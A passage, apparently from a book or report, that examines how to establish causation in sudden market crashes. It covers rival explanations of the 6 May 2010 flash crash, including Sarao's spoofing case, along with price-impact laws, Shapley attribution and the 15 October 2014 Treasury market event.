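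The European Union already has a rule of this type. Its Market Abuse Regulation of 2014 covers orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, and a regulator need not prove intent for that part of the definition. A person is exempt if he establishes that he had legitimate reasons and followed accepted market practice. Purpose therefore still matters, but the trader has to produce the evidence of it. That burden is sensible for a conventional program, since the firm has the source code, the settings and the people who wrote them. But a firm whose program learned its own strategy might, like the regulator, not know the reason for a particular order.

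## The crash of 6 May 2010 and its rival explanations

The cases so far mostly concern the orders of one firm or trader. On 6 May 2010 US share prices collapsed and recovered in little more than half an hour, while thousands of traders and programs reacted to one another. Regulators and academics had unusually detailed records of the trading but still disagreed about what caused the crash.

The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, was already down more than 300 points that afternoon because of worries about Greek government debt. It then lost about 600 more in five minutes. The sudden fall began in the E-mini S&P 500 futures contract and spread to individual shares, some of which traded for a penny.

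The timeline below is in Eastern time and draws mainly on two sources. The first is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes this report at length. The second is *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (2010), a speech by Berman, a senior SEC adviser.

| Time | Event |
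|---|---|
| Morning to mid-afternoon | Buy orders resting in the E-mini book shrink from about 100,000 contracts to fewer than 50,000 |
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company's program starts to sell 75,000 contracts |
| 2:40 | About 15,000 contracts of buy orders remain |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-mini falls by about 3 per cent |
| 2:45:28 | With fewer than 1,050 contracts of buy orders left, the exchange pauses trading for five seconds |
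| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the E-mini soon starts to recover |
| 2:51 | The program finishes selling |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | More than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds take place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 levels |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its earlier price |

### One large order

The staff report gave the 2:32 order the leading role. The seller, which the press identified as Waddell & Reed of Kansas, wanted to protect its shareholdings against a further fall. Its 75,000 contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, and the sale was the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position so far that year. Each minute the program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time. High-frequency traders and other intermediaries bought many of the contracts at first. Arbitrageurs also bought E-minis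 and sold shares or funds that follow the same index, which carried the selling into the stock market.

The program's rule made it sell faster whenever trading volume rose, even if the buyers did not intend to keep what they bought. In the last 15 seconds before the pause, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, passing positions back and forth, but added only about 200 to their holdings. At the program's target of 9 per cent of volume, that much trading would call for it to sell about 2,400 more contracts.

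The day after the report came out, CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, replied that the order made up 1.3 per cent of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9 per cent of the volume while the program was running. In the three and a half minutes before the low, when the price fell fastest, the seller accounted for less than 5 per cent of sales. The program sold more than half of its contracts while the price was rising. CME was defending its own market and a customer, but its figures fit the staff report, which says that the program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45.

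The figure of 5 per cent may partly reflect the program's rule. The program targeted 9 per cent of the previous minute's volume, so its share of current volume fell below 9 per cent when trading grew quickly. If volume doubles from one minute to the next, 9 per cent of the earlier minute's volume is only 4.5 per cent of the later minute's.

A share of total volume is also a poor measure of selling pressure, because it counts traders who sell contracts they bought a few seconds earlier. Kirilenko and colleagues separated these traders from accounts that ended the day with a large position relative to their trading. Between 2:32 and the pause, the large sellers among these accounts sold 33,944 more contracts than the large buyers bought, which is close to the 35,000 the program sold in that time. If the other investors had behaved the same way without the program, their purchases and sales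 would have roughly balanced.

CME's best argument is that the price rose after the pause even though the program sold about 40,000 contracts then, more than it had sold before. The program's selling therefore wasn't always enough to make the price fall. It could still have been a but-for cause of the crash, because conditions changed at the pause. CME itself credited the pause with giving traders time to enter, change and cancel orders, which brought buyers back.

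Berman explained that the same fact had made the staff cautious in their preliminary report. They became more confident after the CFTC analysed trading second by second and concluded that the order had changed other traders' behaviour after a delay of a few minutes. But the records alone could not show how those traders would have behaved without the order.

Researchers even disagreed about how the program sold. Kirilenko and colleagues report that the data firm Nanex believed the seller never used marketable orders, which can trade immediately. If so, the program only posted offers and waited for buyers, which makes it harder to argue that it pushed the price down. Menkveld and Yueshen, who studied the program's trades, found instead that half of its orders were market orders, which trade at once at the best price available.

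Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, supported the staff report with more detailed data. Their analysis was the first of the entire order book at millisecond granularity, according to the abstract reproduced in beSpacific's *The Flash Crash*. They blamed existing market conditions and a large sell order implemented "in a particularly dislocating manner", quoted in FindKnowDo's *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010*. But records consistent with this explanation may also be consistent with others. Aldrich and colleagues cautioned that causation is very difficult to establish because nobody can fully reconstruct the events, as WatersTechnology's *(Still) Deconstructing the Flash Crash* (2016) reports.

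### Why traders withdrew

The staff needed to explain the missing buyers as well as the selling. The CFTC assembled the E-mini data within a few weeks because the contract trades on a single exchange. The SEC took until mid-August to combine the records for shares because every exchange had its own formats. The combined data showed that buy orders disappeared from the stock market only after they had disappeared from the E-mini, so a shortage of buyers for shares had not started the crash.

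The data could not show why firms had stopped buying, so the SEC asked them. Through the summer, teams of 20 or more people interviewed market makers, high-frequency traders, brokers and fund managers, sometimes holding three or four interviews a day. Berman had expected to hear about two technical problems. The New York Stock Exchange had briefly halted automatic trading in some shares, and other exchanges had stopped sending orders to its sister exchange, Arca. Most firms told the SEC that neither problem had stopped them from trading.

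They gave other reasons. Some said they had reached their limits on positions, risk or losses. Others said prices were moving so fast that they suspected an error in their data. They could not trade safely on wrong prices, and did not necessarily want to trade even if the prices were right.

An order record shows a firm's withdrawal whether a loss limit or a suspicion of bad data caused it. But the loss limit is part of a program's algorithm state, and the suspicion may exist only in a trader's mind. The interviews are weaker evidence than log files would have been, because the firms had reason to describe their withdrawal as prudent. But many separate firms gave similar accounts, and the low prices are hard to explain otherwise. Procter & Gamble shares, for example, had fallen by 23 per cent at one point. Berman calculated that $25 million would have bought all the shares that traded in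 the next minute, yet the price fell a further 13 percentage points.

Berman said that he could have given his speech a few months earlier if he had had a consolidated audit trail. The trail could plausibly have saved that time by reducing the work of combining exchange records, but the SEC would still have needed the interviews.

### High-frequency traders

Many people blamed high-frequency traders. In a June 2010 survey, over 80 per cent of US retail advisers named "overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading" as the main contributor to the day's volatility, according to the slides for the Kirilenko study, which are also titled *The Flash Crash*.

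Kirilenko and colleagues examined every E-mini trade during the main session on each day from 3 to 6 May. Their data included the buyer's and seller's accounts and a flag for whose order had been resting in the book. All four researchers had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors, and the staff report drew on an early version of their paper, so the two do not independently confirm each other.

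More than 15,000 accounts had traded, and no list showed which belonged to high-frequency traders. The researchers used behaviour on the three days before the crash to find intermediaries, traders who buy and sell all day without building up large positions. An account qualified if it met three conditions:

- It traded at least 10 contracts on one or more of the three days.
- Its position at the end of the day averaged no more than 5 per cent of its daily volume.
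- Its position during the day typically stayed within 0.5 per cent of its daily volume from where it ended.

They classed the 16 intermediaries with the most trades as High Frequency Traders and the rest, about 189 on an average day, as Market Makers. The 16 accounts made up 34 per cent of trading volume on the three earlier days and 29 per cent on 6 May.

The researchers then compared each group's purchases and sales in every second with the price changes in that second and the previous 20. High Frequency Traders normally bought as the price rose and sold as it fell. This pattern did not change significantly during the crash, but the Market Makers' pattern did. Neither group absorbed much of the selling. High Frequency Traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, and Market Makers never held more than 1,500.

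The data exclude orders that did not trade, so the researchers could not see a trader cancel its bids. This is a serious omission for a crash in which buy orders vanished. The statistical test also pools the 808 seconds between the start of the large order and the pause, so unusual behaviour in the last 15 seconds could fail to show up in the result.

Even if the traders' programs followed their usual rules, those rules could have done more harm in a weaker market. Shortly before the pause, High Frequency Traders aggressively sold about 2,000 contracts, and the price fell significantly further. A sale of 2,000 contracts would have used up about 2 per cent of the buy orders in the book that morning and 13 per cent at 2:40. Just before the pause, the book held buy orders for fewer than 2,000 contracts.

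Another result helps explain how these traders might speed up a fall. They normally accounted for 34 per cent of aggressive buying (buying that fills resting sell orders), but for 58 per cent just before the price rose. Their share of aggressive selling increased similarly before the price fell. They seem to have taken the last orders at the old price before slower traders could cancel them. Without the order messages, Kirilenko and colleagues could not tell whether the traders were reacting to changes in other people's orders or to private information.

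Berman reported that 17 high-frequency firms became net aggressive sellers in the stock market in the 15 minutes before 2:45, in line with the market as a whole. He concluded that they did not appear to have directly caused the selling but "did ride that wave down".

### Trouble before 2:32

Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2011) looked for the cause in the hours before the large order. They argued that the E-mini's order flow had become "toxic", meaning that intermediaries kept losing money to traders who knew more than they did. Intermediaries in that position eventually stop quoting prices.

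Their measure, called VPIN, divides trading into buckets that each contain the same number of contracts, V. It then takes the average imbalance between buying and selling over the last n buckets:

VPIN = (sum of |contracts sold − contracts bought| over n buckets) / (n × V)

"Sold" here means that the seller started the trade. If sellers start the trades for 6,500 of the 10,000 contracts in a bucket and buyers start the trades for the other 3,500, the imbalance is 3,000 and the bucket's value is 0.3. Easley and colleagues had to estimate these numbers from price changes. They found abnormally high values in the hours before the crash and suggested that regulators could use VPIN as a warning signal.

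Andersen and Bondarenko (2014) disputed this in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*. They found that VPIN peaked after the crash, not before it, that it predicted short-term volatility poorly, and that most of its apparent predictive power came from a mechanical link with trading volume. Easley and colleagues replied that their critics had not applied the measure as intended. Part of this dispute is about measurement, and the exchange's own flag for whose order was resting can replace the estimates. But even a correctly measured peak before the crash would show only that selling was unusually one-sided, not that intermediaries withdrew for that reason.

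Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) proposed a different weakness, a breakdown of arbitrage between the E-mini and SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. Arbitrage between the two normally gives E-mini sellers access to the much larger pool of buyers in the stock market. If arbitrageurs stop, those sellers have to find buyers among E-mini traders alone, so a sale of a given size moves the price further.

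This fits the finding by Kirilenko and colleagues that most of the excess selling went to "opportunistic" accounts, which hold larger positions than intermediaries do and were probably engaged in arbitrage. It also fits the staff report, if arbitrage spread the selling to shares for several minutes and then broke down. But the direction of causation is unclear. Arbitrageurs may have stopped because prices were already falling too fast to trust, which is the reason many stock traders gave the SEC for stopping. In that case the crash caused the breakdown, though the breakdown could still have made the rest of the fall worse.

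### Navinder Sarao's sell orders

In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, the CFTC filed a civil complaint against Navinder Sarao, the London trader whose software led to the Thakkar trial. The US Justice Department brought 22 criminal counts against him, including fraud, manipulation and spoofing. In *Authorities Offer Revisionism About Flash Crash* (2015), a writer for CAIA, an investment association, remarked that he had thought the matter was settled and that the answer was Waddell & Reed.

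Sarao used a program that placed several large sell orders at neighbouring prices above the best offer, a practice called layering. The CFTC alleged that the program placed each order at least three price steps away and moved it with the market, so that it stayed out of buyers' reach. On 6 May the program ran for more than two hours before Sarao switched it off at about 2:40. In that time it changed or replaced orders worth about $200 million some 19,000 times.

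Orders that keep moving away from buyers suggest that the trader doesn't want to sell. Sarao's instructions to programmers made the case much stronger. According to the criminal complaint, he asked for a "cancel if close" function, which would cancel an order if the market came near it. He also complained in an email that other traders were filling his "spoofs" and costing him money. In November 2016 he pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to the time he had already served and a year of home confinement.

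Sarao's plea did not settle whether he had helped to cause the crash, because spoofing is a crime even if it does not move the price. The CFTC held him "at least significantly responsible" for the imbalance between sell and buy orders in the E-mini book. Orders far from the current price could plausibly have an effect in this way, because the exchange publishes the orders at ten price levels on either side of the last trade. Other programs could see Sarao's orders and might have lowered or cancelled their own bids.

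Aldrich and colleagues considered it "highly unlikely" that Sarao's orders had caused the crash or that he could have foreseen it. The size of the orders supports this view. At the price implied by the mutual fund company's sale, his $200 million in orders came to about 3,700 contracts, roughly a tenth of what the company actually sold before the pause. Sarao had also spoofed on many other days without a crash.

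The timing is better evidence against a strong, immediate effect from Sarao's orders. When he switched off his program, a large block of sell orders disappeared from the book. Programs that had been reacting to those orders should have become more willing to buy, but prices fell faster.

The timing is easier to reconcile with a slow effect from Sarao's sell orders than with an immediate one. Buy orders had fallen from about 50,000 contracts to 15,000 by 2:40 p.m., and his program was running for much of that decline. Traders who had left may not have returned as soon as his orders disappeared. But the bad news from Europe and another trader's large sell order could also have driven them away, and no record can show whether they would have stayed without Sarao's orders.

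### Trigger, precondition and amplifier

Some of these disagreements come from different uses of the word "cause", which can mean a precondition, a trigger or an amplifier. A precondition is a market condition that makes a crash possible, such as a shortage of buy orders. A trigger is an event that starts the fall. An amplifier is a reaction to the fall that makes it larger.

Suppose the order book holds buy orders for 15,000 contracts. A fund sells 9,000, and other programs react by selling another 9,000. These sales use up all the buy orders, and the price collapses. The price would not have collapsed if the book had held buy orders for 50,000 contracts, if the fund had not sold, or if the other programs had not reacted. The thin book, the sale and the reaction are all but-for causes, so evidence that one of them was necessary does not rule out the others.

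CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton took this view the day after the staff report, writing in *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit" (Chilton, 2010). On his account, an existing scarcity of buyers was a precondition for the crash, and the 75,000-contract sale triggered it by sending the markets "into shock".

Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues described the role of high-frequency traders in three ways. In a 2011 draft of *The Flash Crash*, they concluded that these traders "did not trigger" the crash but made volatility worse. In their slides, they wrote that the traders "did not cause" it, which is true only if amplifying a crash does not count as causing it. In the final paper, published in the Journal of Finance in 2017, they claimed only that the traders' pattern of trading did not change as prices fell. They added that their comparison of holdings and prices supported no causal inference,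 because each affects the other. The final wording is the best supported of the three, but it answers a narrower question than most people were asking.

The dispute over Sarao has a similar gap. According to the CFTC, he was partly responsible for the imbalance, a precondition of the crash, whereas Aldrich and colleagues denied that his orders caused the crash as a whole. Both could be right, but the CFTC would still need to show that the market would have held up better without his orders.

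Regulators could act before choosing a main cause. By October 2010 the SEC had approved a trial in which exchanges paused trading in a share that moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. Berman acknowledged that such measures treat the symptom. They are useful because they work under several explanations, as disconnecting Knight's router would have.

### What better records could settle

Other disagreements persisted because someone lacked data. The exchange's records can show whether the large seller used market orders. Until the SEC combined its data, it was also unclear whether buyers had disappeared first from futures or from shares. Studying Sarao's effect requires data on orders that never traded, which Aldrich and colleagues had but Kirilenko and colleagues did not.

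The breakdown of arbitrage would still be hard to study today. Because the CAT covers SPY but not the E-mini, an investigator would have to match two sets of records to determine which market's price changed first. Arbitrage programs react within milliseconds, so a clock error of a few milliseconds could reverse the apparent order of events. The SEC staff mostly grouped their data by the minute, which was enough to trace how buyers disappeared but too coarse to show which market moved first.

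The CFTC had the full E-mini order book, including Sarao's orders, within weeks of the crash, but did not charge him until 2015. His orders did not trade, so an analyst looking for heavy selling had little reason to notice them.

### What other programs would have done

A record of every order in every market, with perfect clocks and the name of each trader, would still leave three questions open. Would the price have collapsed if the mutual fund company's program had included a price limit? Would more buyers have stayed if Sarao had not traded? Would the E-mini have recovered without the five-second pause? The answers depend on how other traders would have reacted to conditions that did not occur.

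With the source code and each program's state at 2:32, an investigator could rerun the programs without Sarao's orders. The investigator would need to run hundreds of them together, including programs from the stock market, rather than one at a time on the recorded prices, because each program's orders would change the market that the others reacted to. Researchers who lack the real programs have simulated the crash, but they have to supply the other traders' rules themselves.

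Some of the reactions were human decisions rather than programmed responses. Some traders switched off their systems because they no longer trusted the prices, and many of them might not know what they would have done if the E-mini had fallen by 2 per cent instead of 5.

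## Estimating how much of a price move one trader caused

Estimating how much of a fall one trader caused can be hard, even in a market with only two programs. Suppose, for simplicity, that any sale of 100 contracts lowers the price by 2 points. Program A sells 100 contracts, then program C sells another 100, and the price falls by 4 points in total.

C may have a stop-loss rule that makes it sell only after the price has fallen by 2 points. Without A, C would not have sold and the price would not have moved, so A's effect is the whole 4 points. But C may instead sell at a set time each day. C would then have sold without A, and the price would have fallen by 2 points anyway, so A's effect is only 2 points. The order record is the same in both cases.

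One shortcut is to delete A's orders from the record and replay the rest through a copy of the exchange's matching software, but this keeps any orders that other traders placed because of A. C's sale stays in the replay, so the price still falls by 2 points and the analyst concludes that A's effect was 2. That is correct if C was on a timer, but only half the true figure if C had a stop-loss rule. The replay can also overstate A's effect. If a bargain hunter bought only because A had pushed the price down, the replay would keep his purchase and show too high a price without A.

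### Effects that add up to more than the fall

Under the stop-loss rule, C's but-for effect is 2 points, because A's sale alone would have lowered the price by 2. A's effect of 4 and C's effect of 2 add up to 6, although the price fell by only 4. The last 2 points required both A's sale and C's reaction, so both effects include them. A court that charged each firm for its but-for effect would collect damages for 6 points.

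The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing the gains from cooperation, is one way to divide the fall without counting any of it twice. It adds the programs to the market one at a time, in every possible sequence, and averages what each program contributes:

| Sequence | A contributes | C contributes |
|---|---|---|
| A joins first, then C | 2 | 2 |
| C joins first, then A | 4 | 0 |
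| Average | 3 | 1 |

When C joins first, nothing triggers its rule, so it contributes nothing. A's arrival then produces the whole fall. The shares of 3 and 1 add up to 4. If C instead trades on a timer, each program's share is 2.

The split of 3 and 1 is a convention. Shapley proved that only this method of dividing a total meets a short list of conditions, including that the shares add up to the total and that a participant who never changes the result gets nothing. But a court could have good reasons to divide the fall differently. It might hold A responsible for all 4 points if A's sale was manipulative and C belonged to an ordinary investor limiting his losses.

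To use the Shapley value, the investigator also has to find out C's rule, because the zero in the table depends on it. The number of hypothetical markets doubles with each added program. Dividing a crash among just the 16 accounts that Kirilenko and colleagues classed as high-frequency traders in 2010 would require an estimate for each of 65,536 (2¹⁶) combinations of them.

### The square-root law

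An analyst who doesn't know the programs' rules can still ask how far prices usually move when somebody buys or sells a given amount. Large investors normally split a parent order into many child orders and send them over minutes or hours. Across many markets, the average price impact of the parent order roughly follows the square-root law:

ΔP/P ≈ Yσ√(Q/V)

Here ΔP/P is the fractional change in price, measured in the direction of the order, from just before the first child order to just after the last. σ is the daily volatility, a typical day's fractional price movement. Q is the size of the parent order, V is the amount traded in a day, and Y is a constant close to 1. If σ is 2 per cent and Y is 1, an order for 1 per cent of the day's volume moves the price by 0.2 per cent. An order four times as large moves it by 0.4 per cent.

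Under the square-root law, a parent order's price impact is proportional to the square root of its size, Q. Researchers long struggled to test this properly because public data omit traders' identities, so nobody can tell which child orders belong together, and a hedge fund's own records cover only its own trades. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, had every order sent to the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019, with identifiers that let them group orders by trading desk. They treated consecutive market orders in the same direction from the same desk as one parent order. For each stock, they then assumed that impact is proportional to Q^δ and estimated δ, which is 0.5 under the square-root law.

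The exchange changed its trading system in 2015, so the study analyzed each stock's data from before and after the change separately, which gave 2,299 estimates of the exponent δ. They averaged 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.071. To measure how much of that spread was chance, the study simulated prices for which δ was exactly 0.5. The simulated estimates also averaged 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.062, so most of the variation between stocks could come from limited data. The exponent also averaged close to 0.5 for the 1,293 most active desks, but the individual estimates were much less precise.

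This is strong evidence about how impact grows with the size of an order, at least in Tokyo. The level of impact is less certain, because the constant Y averaged 0.84 when Sato and Kanazawa estimated it by stock and 1.50 by desk. Some of their parent orders may also combine separate decisions, since a broker's desk can buy for one client and then for another.

### Mechanical impact or information

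Buying can raise a price mechanically, by using up the cheapest sell orders so that the next buyer has to pay more. It can also raise the price because other traders suspect that the buyer has information they lack. Economists have traditionally emphasised information, while many physicists who study markets favour the mechanical explanation.

The distinction matters for but-for causation, because a buyer acting on news that others were about to act on may only have made the price rise sooner than it otherwise would have.

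In *The "double" square-root law* (2025), Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues use Tokyo data from 2012 to 2018 to argue for the mechanical explanation. They kept the real sequence of market orders but randomly shuffled the trader identifiers. They then built "synthetic" parent orders from consecutive orders in the same direction that now carried the same identifier. No trader had planned these parent orders, and they began and ended at different times from the real ones, yet their average impact followed the same square-root law.

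They also found a square-root law for child orders. On average, the impact of a single child order of size q is proportional to √q and then fades in proportion to one over the square root of time. The impact of N equal child orders sent at regular intervals is therefore roughly proportional to:

√q × (1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√N) ≈ √q × 2√N = 2√Q

The last step uses Q = Nq. So the law for large orders can follow from the law for small ones, without anyone recognising that a large order is under way. This counts against theories in which impact depends on market makers detecting the start of a large order.

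But the shuffling test does not rule out information as a cause, because it changes only which trader each order is attributed to and leaves the real orders and prices in place. If well-informed buyers pushed up a share's price at 10:00, the shuffled data still contain the rise and their orders, now under other names. The other traders never saw the names. A market maker who cannot tell informed buyers from uninformed ones has to respond to both the same way, so even an uninformed order may move the price because others fear it is informed.

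Theory doesn't settle the matter either. Maitrier and colleagues describe two models: one by Saddier and Marsili, in which market makers try to infer what traders know, and a mechanical one based on hidden supply and demand. Both predict a square-root law and the same rate at which impact fades once a large order is complete.

Random orders are a better test, because the sender has no information that could move the price. Maitrier and colleagues mention an unpublished 2010 experiment which found that random orders had a similar impact to other orders. Knight Capital's faulty router accidentally did something similar on a much larger scale. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10 per cent. Other traders may have thought that Knight knew something, but an estimate of what the orders caused should include any effect of that suspicion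 as well as the mechanical effect, because neither would have existed without the orders.

### The 75,000 contracts of May 2010

Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, provide the figures needed to apply the law to the mutual fund company's order in the crash of 6 May 2010. They value the order at $4.37 billion, based on an index level of 1,164. In the previous month, E-mini trading averaged $132 billion a day and share trading $161 billion, and daily volatility was 1.07 per cent. They treat futures and shares as one market because arbitrage connects them, which makes the order 1.49 per cent of a day's volume. With Y equal to 1, the square-root law gives:

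1.07% × √0.0149 ≈ 0.13%

The E-mini actually fell by 5.12 per cent between 2:40 and 2:45, from 1,113 to 1,056. The law accounts for about 1.5 of those 57 points. Counting only the E-mini market towards V raises the estimate to 0.19 per cent. The program had sold only about 35,000 contracts by the time the price reached its low, and using that number with the combined market lowers the estimate to 0.09 per cent.

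Kyle and Obizhaeva think that estimates of this kind are far too low for the stock market as a whole. They argue that markets run at different speeds. In an ordinary share, a new large trading decision, which they call a bet, arrives about every four minutes. In the whole US stock market, one arrives about every second. One day in the whole market therefore contains as many bets as about 225 days in the share, and an order for 5 per cent of a day's volume is much larger compared with the usual flow of bets. Their formula for the price impact is approximately:

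0.05% × (daily dollar volume / $40 million)^(1/3) × (σ / 2%)^(4/3) × (Q / 1% of V)

The benchmark is a share with $40 million of daily trading and 2 per cent volatility, where an order for 1 per cent of a day's volume moves the price by an estimated 0.05 per cent. That estimate comes from more than 400,000 orders placed when US institutions moved money between fund managers from 2001 to 2005. For the 2010 order, after an adjustment for inflation, the three factors in brackets are 18.8, 0.434 and 1.49. The predicted fall is 0.61 per cent, about an eighth of the actual fall.

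They applied the formula to five crashes:

| Crash and sellers | Actual fall | Kyle and Obizhaeva's formula | Square-root law, Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1929, investors who had borrowed to buy shares | 25% | 46.43% | 3.21% |
| October 1987, portfolio insurers | 32% | 16.77% | 1.10% |
| Three days later, a seller whom the press named as George Soros | 22% | 6.27% | 1.30% |
| January 2008, Société Générale | 9.44% | 10.79% | 0.58% |
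| May 2010, the 75,000 contracts | 5.12% | 0.61% | 0.13% |

The formula does much better than the square-root law, and its estimate for 2008 is impressively close. But the comparison provides little evidence of how reliably the formula identifies causes. Kyle and Obizhaeva chose crashes for which the amount of selling later became public, usually because officials or a bank investigated after prices had collapsed. The table omits large sales that caused no crash, so it can't show whether the formula predicts falls that never happen.

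The formula's better results also depend on assuming that impact is proportional to order size. Kyle and Obizhaeva acknowledge that the square-root version fits individual stocks somewhat better, although the proportional version does slightly better for the very largest orders in the most active stocks. The evidence for the square root is strong in Tokyo, where the most common parent orders were between 0.1 and 1 per cent of daily volume. The 2010 order, at 1.49 per cent, was somewhat larger, but it was still within the range of sizes in the Tokyo data, which include a few orders of about 10 per cent.

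Kyle and Obizhaeva think the speed of the 2010 sale probably explains why their estimate is too low. The program finished in about 20 minutes, whereas two earlier orders of similar size took five or six hours. In one of their other models, the temporary part of price impact is proportional to the speed of trading. Selling 15 times as fast would then raise the estimate from 0.61 to about 9 per cent, more than the actual fall. This makes the order a plausible cause of the whole crash, but the test is weak because a fall of 2 or 8 per cent would also have fitted between those two estimates.

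Maitrier and colleagues found that in Tokyo, the time taken to complete an order made almost no difference to its average impact. That conflicts with Kyle and Obizhaeva's explanation, unless the Tokyo result does not apply to the market in May 2010. It may well not, because it holds only when the order is not too large a share of current trading, and the program was aiming for 9 per cent of volume while buyers were disappearing.

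### From an average to a single event

Even an exact average could not show how much of the 2010 crash the order caused. Suppose, in the earlier example, that C's owner runs the stop-loss program on one day in ten, chosen at random. A's sale then lowers the price by 4 points on days when C is running and by 2 points on other days, for an average effect of 2.2. The average helps A's owner plan a sale, but A's effect is never 2.2 on any one day. To know which figure applies to a given day, an investigator has to know whether C was running.

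Prices also move for other reasons. If volatility were 1.07 per cent a day and constant throughout the day, the market would typically move by about 0.24 per cent in the 19 minutes the program took to sell. That is nearly twice the square-root estimate of the order's effect. Researchers can detect such a small effect by averaging over thousands of orders, because the unrelated movements mostly cancel out, but they don't cancel out in a single event.

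The law has no term for the state of the order book either. Q, V and σ would be the same whether the order arrived that morning, when the E-mini book held about 100,000 contracts of buy orders, or at 2:40, when it held about 15,000. The estimate of 0.13 per cent is therefore poor evidence that the order was harmless. It shows that an order of that size does not usually cause a crash, but not whether this one did in a market with few buyers.

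### The Treasury market on 15 October 2014

Four years later, US regulators had better data on who had traded when they investigated another sudden price move, this time in Treasury securities, the bonds with which the US government borrows. A Treasury's yield, the annual return to a buyer, falls when its price rises. On 15 October 2014, the yield on the 10-year Treasury note fell from 2.02 to 1.86 per cent in just over six minutes, starting at 9:33 a.m., and was back at 1.99 per cent five minutes later. The yield had moved over a wider range within a day only three times since 1998, each time after important policy news, but there was no obvious news to explain this move.

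*The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (U.S. Department of the Treasury, 2015) presents the findings of staff from five US agencies. They had order and trade data from the two main electronic platforms for Treasuries and from the futures exchange, with participant identifiers and timestamps precise to the millisecond or finer. They also obtained data for 16 other days, four of them volatile, for comparison.

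A retail sales report at 8:30 had been slightly worse than expected. The yield fell 0.11 percentage points in the next 25 minutes, although a surprise of that size would normally lower it by about 0.02. That reaction may help explain why the market was already fragile by 9:33, but not why the price rose sharply and fell back more than an hour after the news.

#### Who traded

Principal trading firms, which trade with their own money and almost entirely by computer, were the most active participants. They normally accounted for over half of trading. While prices were rising after 9:33, their share reached 73.5 per cent in the 10-year note and 68.4 per cent in its futures. Banks' share fell, but the amount they traded rose because total volume was six to ten times its usual level.

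Trading firms sent most of the aggressive buy orders as the price rose and most of the aggressive sell orders as it fell. But they also supplied many of the resting orders on the other side, so their combined position barely changed. One possible explanation was that market makers were hedging. A market maker whose offers keep filling in a rising market becomes short, and may buy some contracts back to reduce the risk. To test this, the staff checked the positions behind individual algorithms' trades. Most of the aggressive purchases increased an existing position, whereas a hedge would have reduced it. The staff concluded that some programs were making markets and others were buying into the rise.

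The identifiers in the order record let the staff reject a reasonable explanation that the combined figures for trading firms would have supported, but they did not show why the other programs were buying. A program that follows price trends could have added to its position in this way, and so could one with its own forecast of bond prices.

#### Why the staff named no single cause

The staff found no exceptionally large trade and no position change big enough to explain the move. Two large orders to buy futures, for 3,000 and 2,100 contracts, arrived in the first minute of the rise. Sell orders thinned out around the same time, but the price did not jump. Trades as large as those two orders were common on the comparison days.

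They did find several other unusual conditions:

- Between 9:30 and 9:45, the quantity of orders resting in the book for the 10-year note was about a fifth of its average for that time of day. Trading firms had cut the size of their orders, while banks quoted worse prices and at times offered almost nothing for sale.
- Just before the rise, a few firms that traded little cancelled a very large number of futures orders far from the market price. The cancellations slowed the exchange's computers, and some trading programs change their behaviour when they detect such delays.
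- While prices were rising, 14.9 per cent of trading in the 10-year note had the same firm on both sides, compared with 5.6 per cent on the comparison days. This may happen by accident when a firm runs several algorithms, or a trader may do it deliberately to mislead others. The staff made no finding about whether any of it was unlawful.
- At about 9:39, some large sell orders in the 30-year futures contract came within the ten price levels that the exchange displays. Prices began to fall at around the same time, although most of those orders never traded.

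Any of these could have contributed. The sell orders at 9:39 are an especially plausible reason for the reversal, because other programs could suddenly see them. But the timing would look the same if buying had run out for some other reason just as the price reached that level. The comparison days don't help much, because none of them had all but one of the same conditions. The staff therefore described conditions that probably contributed and did not conclude what caused the move.

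Kyle and Obizhaeva suggest that one fast buyer could have been responsible, but they wrongly assume that the staff had no audit-trail data identifying individual traders. A large buyer could still have been responsible if it had traded in markets missing from the data, which left out trades between dealers and their customers, as well as interest-rate swaps and options. Only the dealers' hedging trades would then have appeared in the staff's records.

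#### Later research

*Fragilities in the U.S. Treasury Market*, by International Monetary Fund economists Bouveret, Breuer and colleagues (2015), argues that traditional market makers had increasingly stopped holding risk themselves and were passing it on, while electronic firms had taken over part of their role. This structure could explain why the market was vulnerable, but something else must account for the timing, because it was in place for some time before 15 October and remained afterwards.

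Levine, Hale and Floridi argue in *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash* that very brief crashes in individual shares contributed to the move in Treasuries. They counted these crashes in the three minutes between the opening of the US stock market at 9:30 and the start of the move. The staff had found no clear link between the opening and the move. A burst of crashes in shares just beforehand would make a link more likely, but the same nervousness could have caused both the crashes and the move. In that case, preventing the crashes would not have affected the move in Treasuries.

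Brokers that belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority have had to report their Treasury trades since July 2017, according to Liberty Street Economics (2019), a blog by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. An investigator could now see many of the customer trades that were missing in 2014. But five years after the event, Liberty Street Economics still said yields had plunged and rebounded "for no obvious reason".

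### Simulated markets

Researchers can also try to rebuild the missing reactions in an agent-based simulation, a computer model of a market with many artificial traders. The modeller writes a rule for each type of trader: one might buy when the price is below its estimate of value, another might follow trends, and a market maker might stop quoting once it holds too many contracts. A simulated exchange matches their orders. To estimate the effect of one trader, the modeller removes that trader and runs the simulation again. The other traders can react to the absence, which they cannot do when an analyst replays recorded orders.

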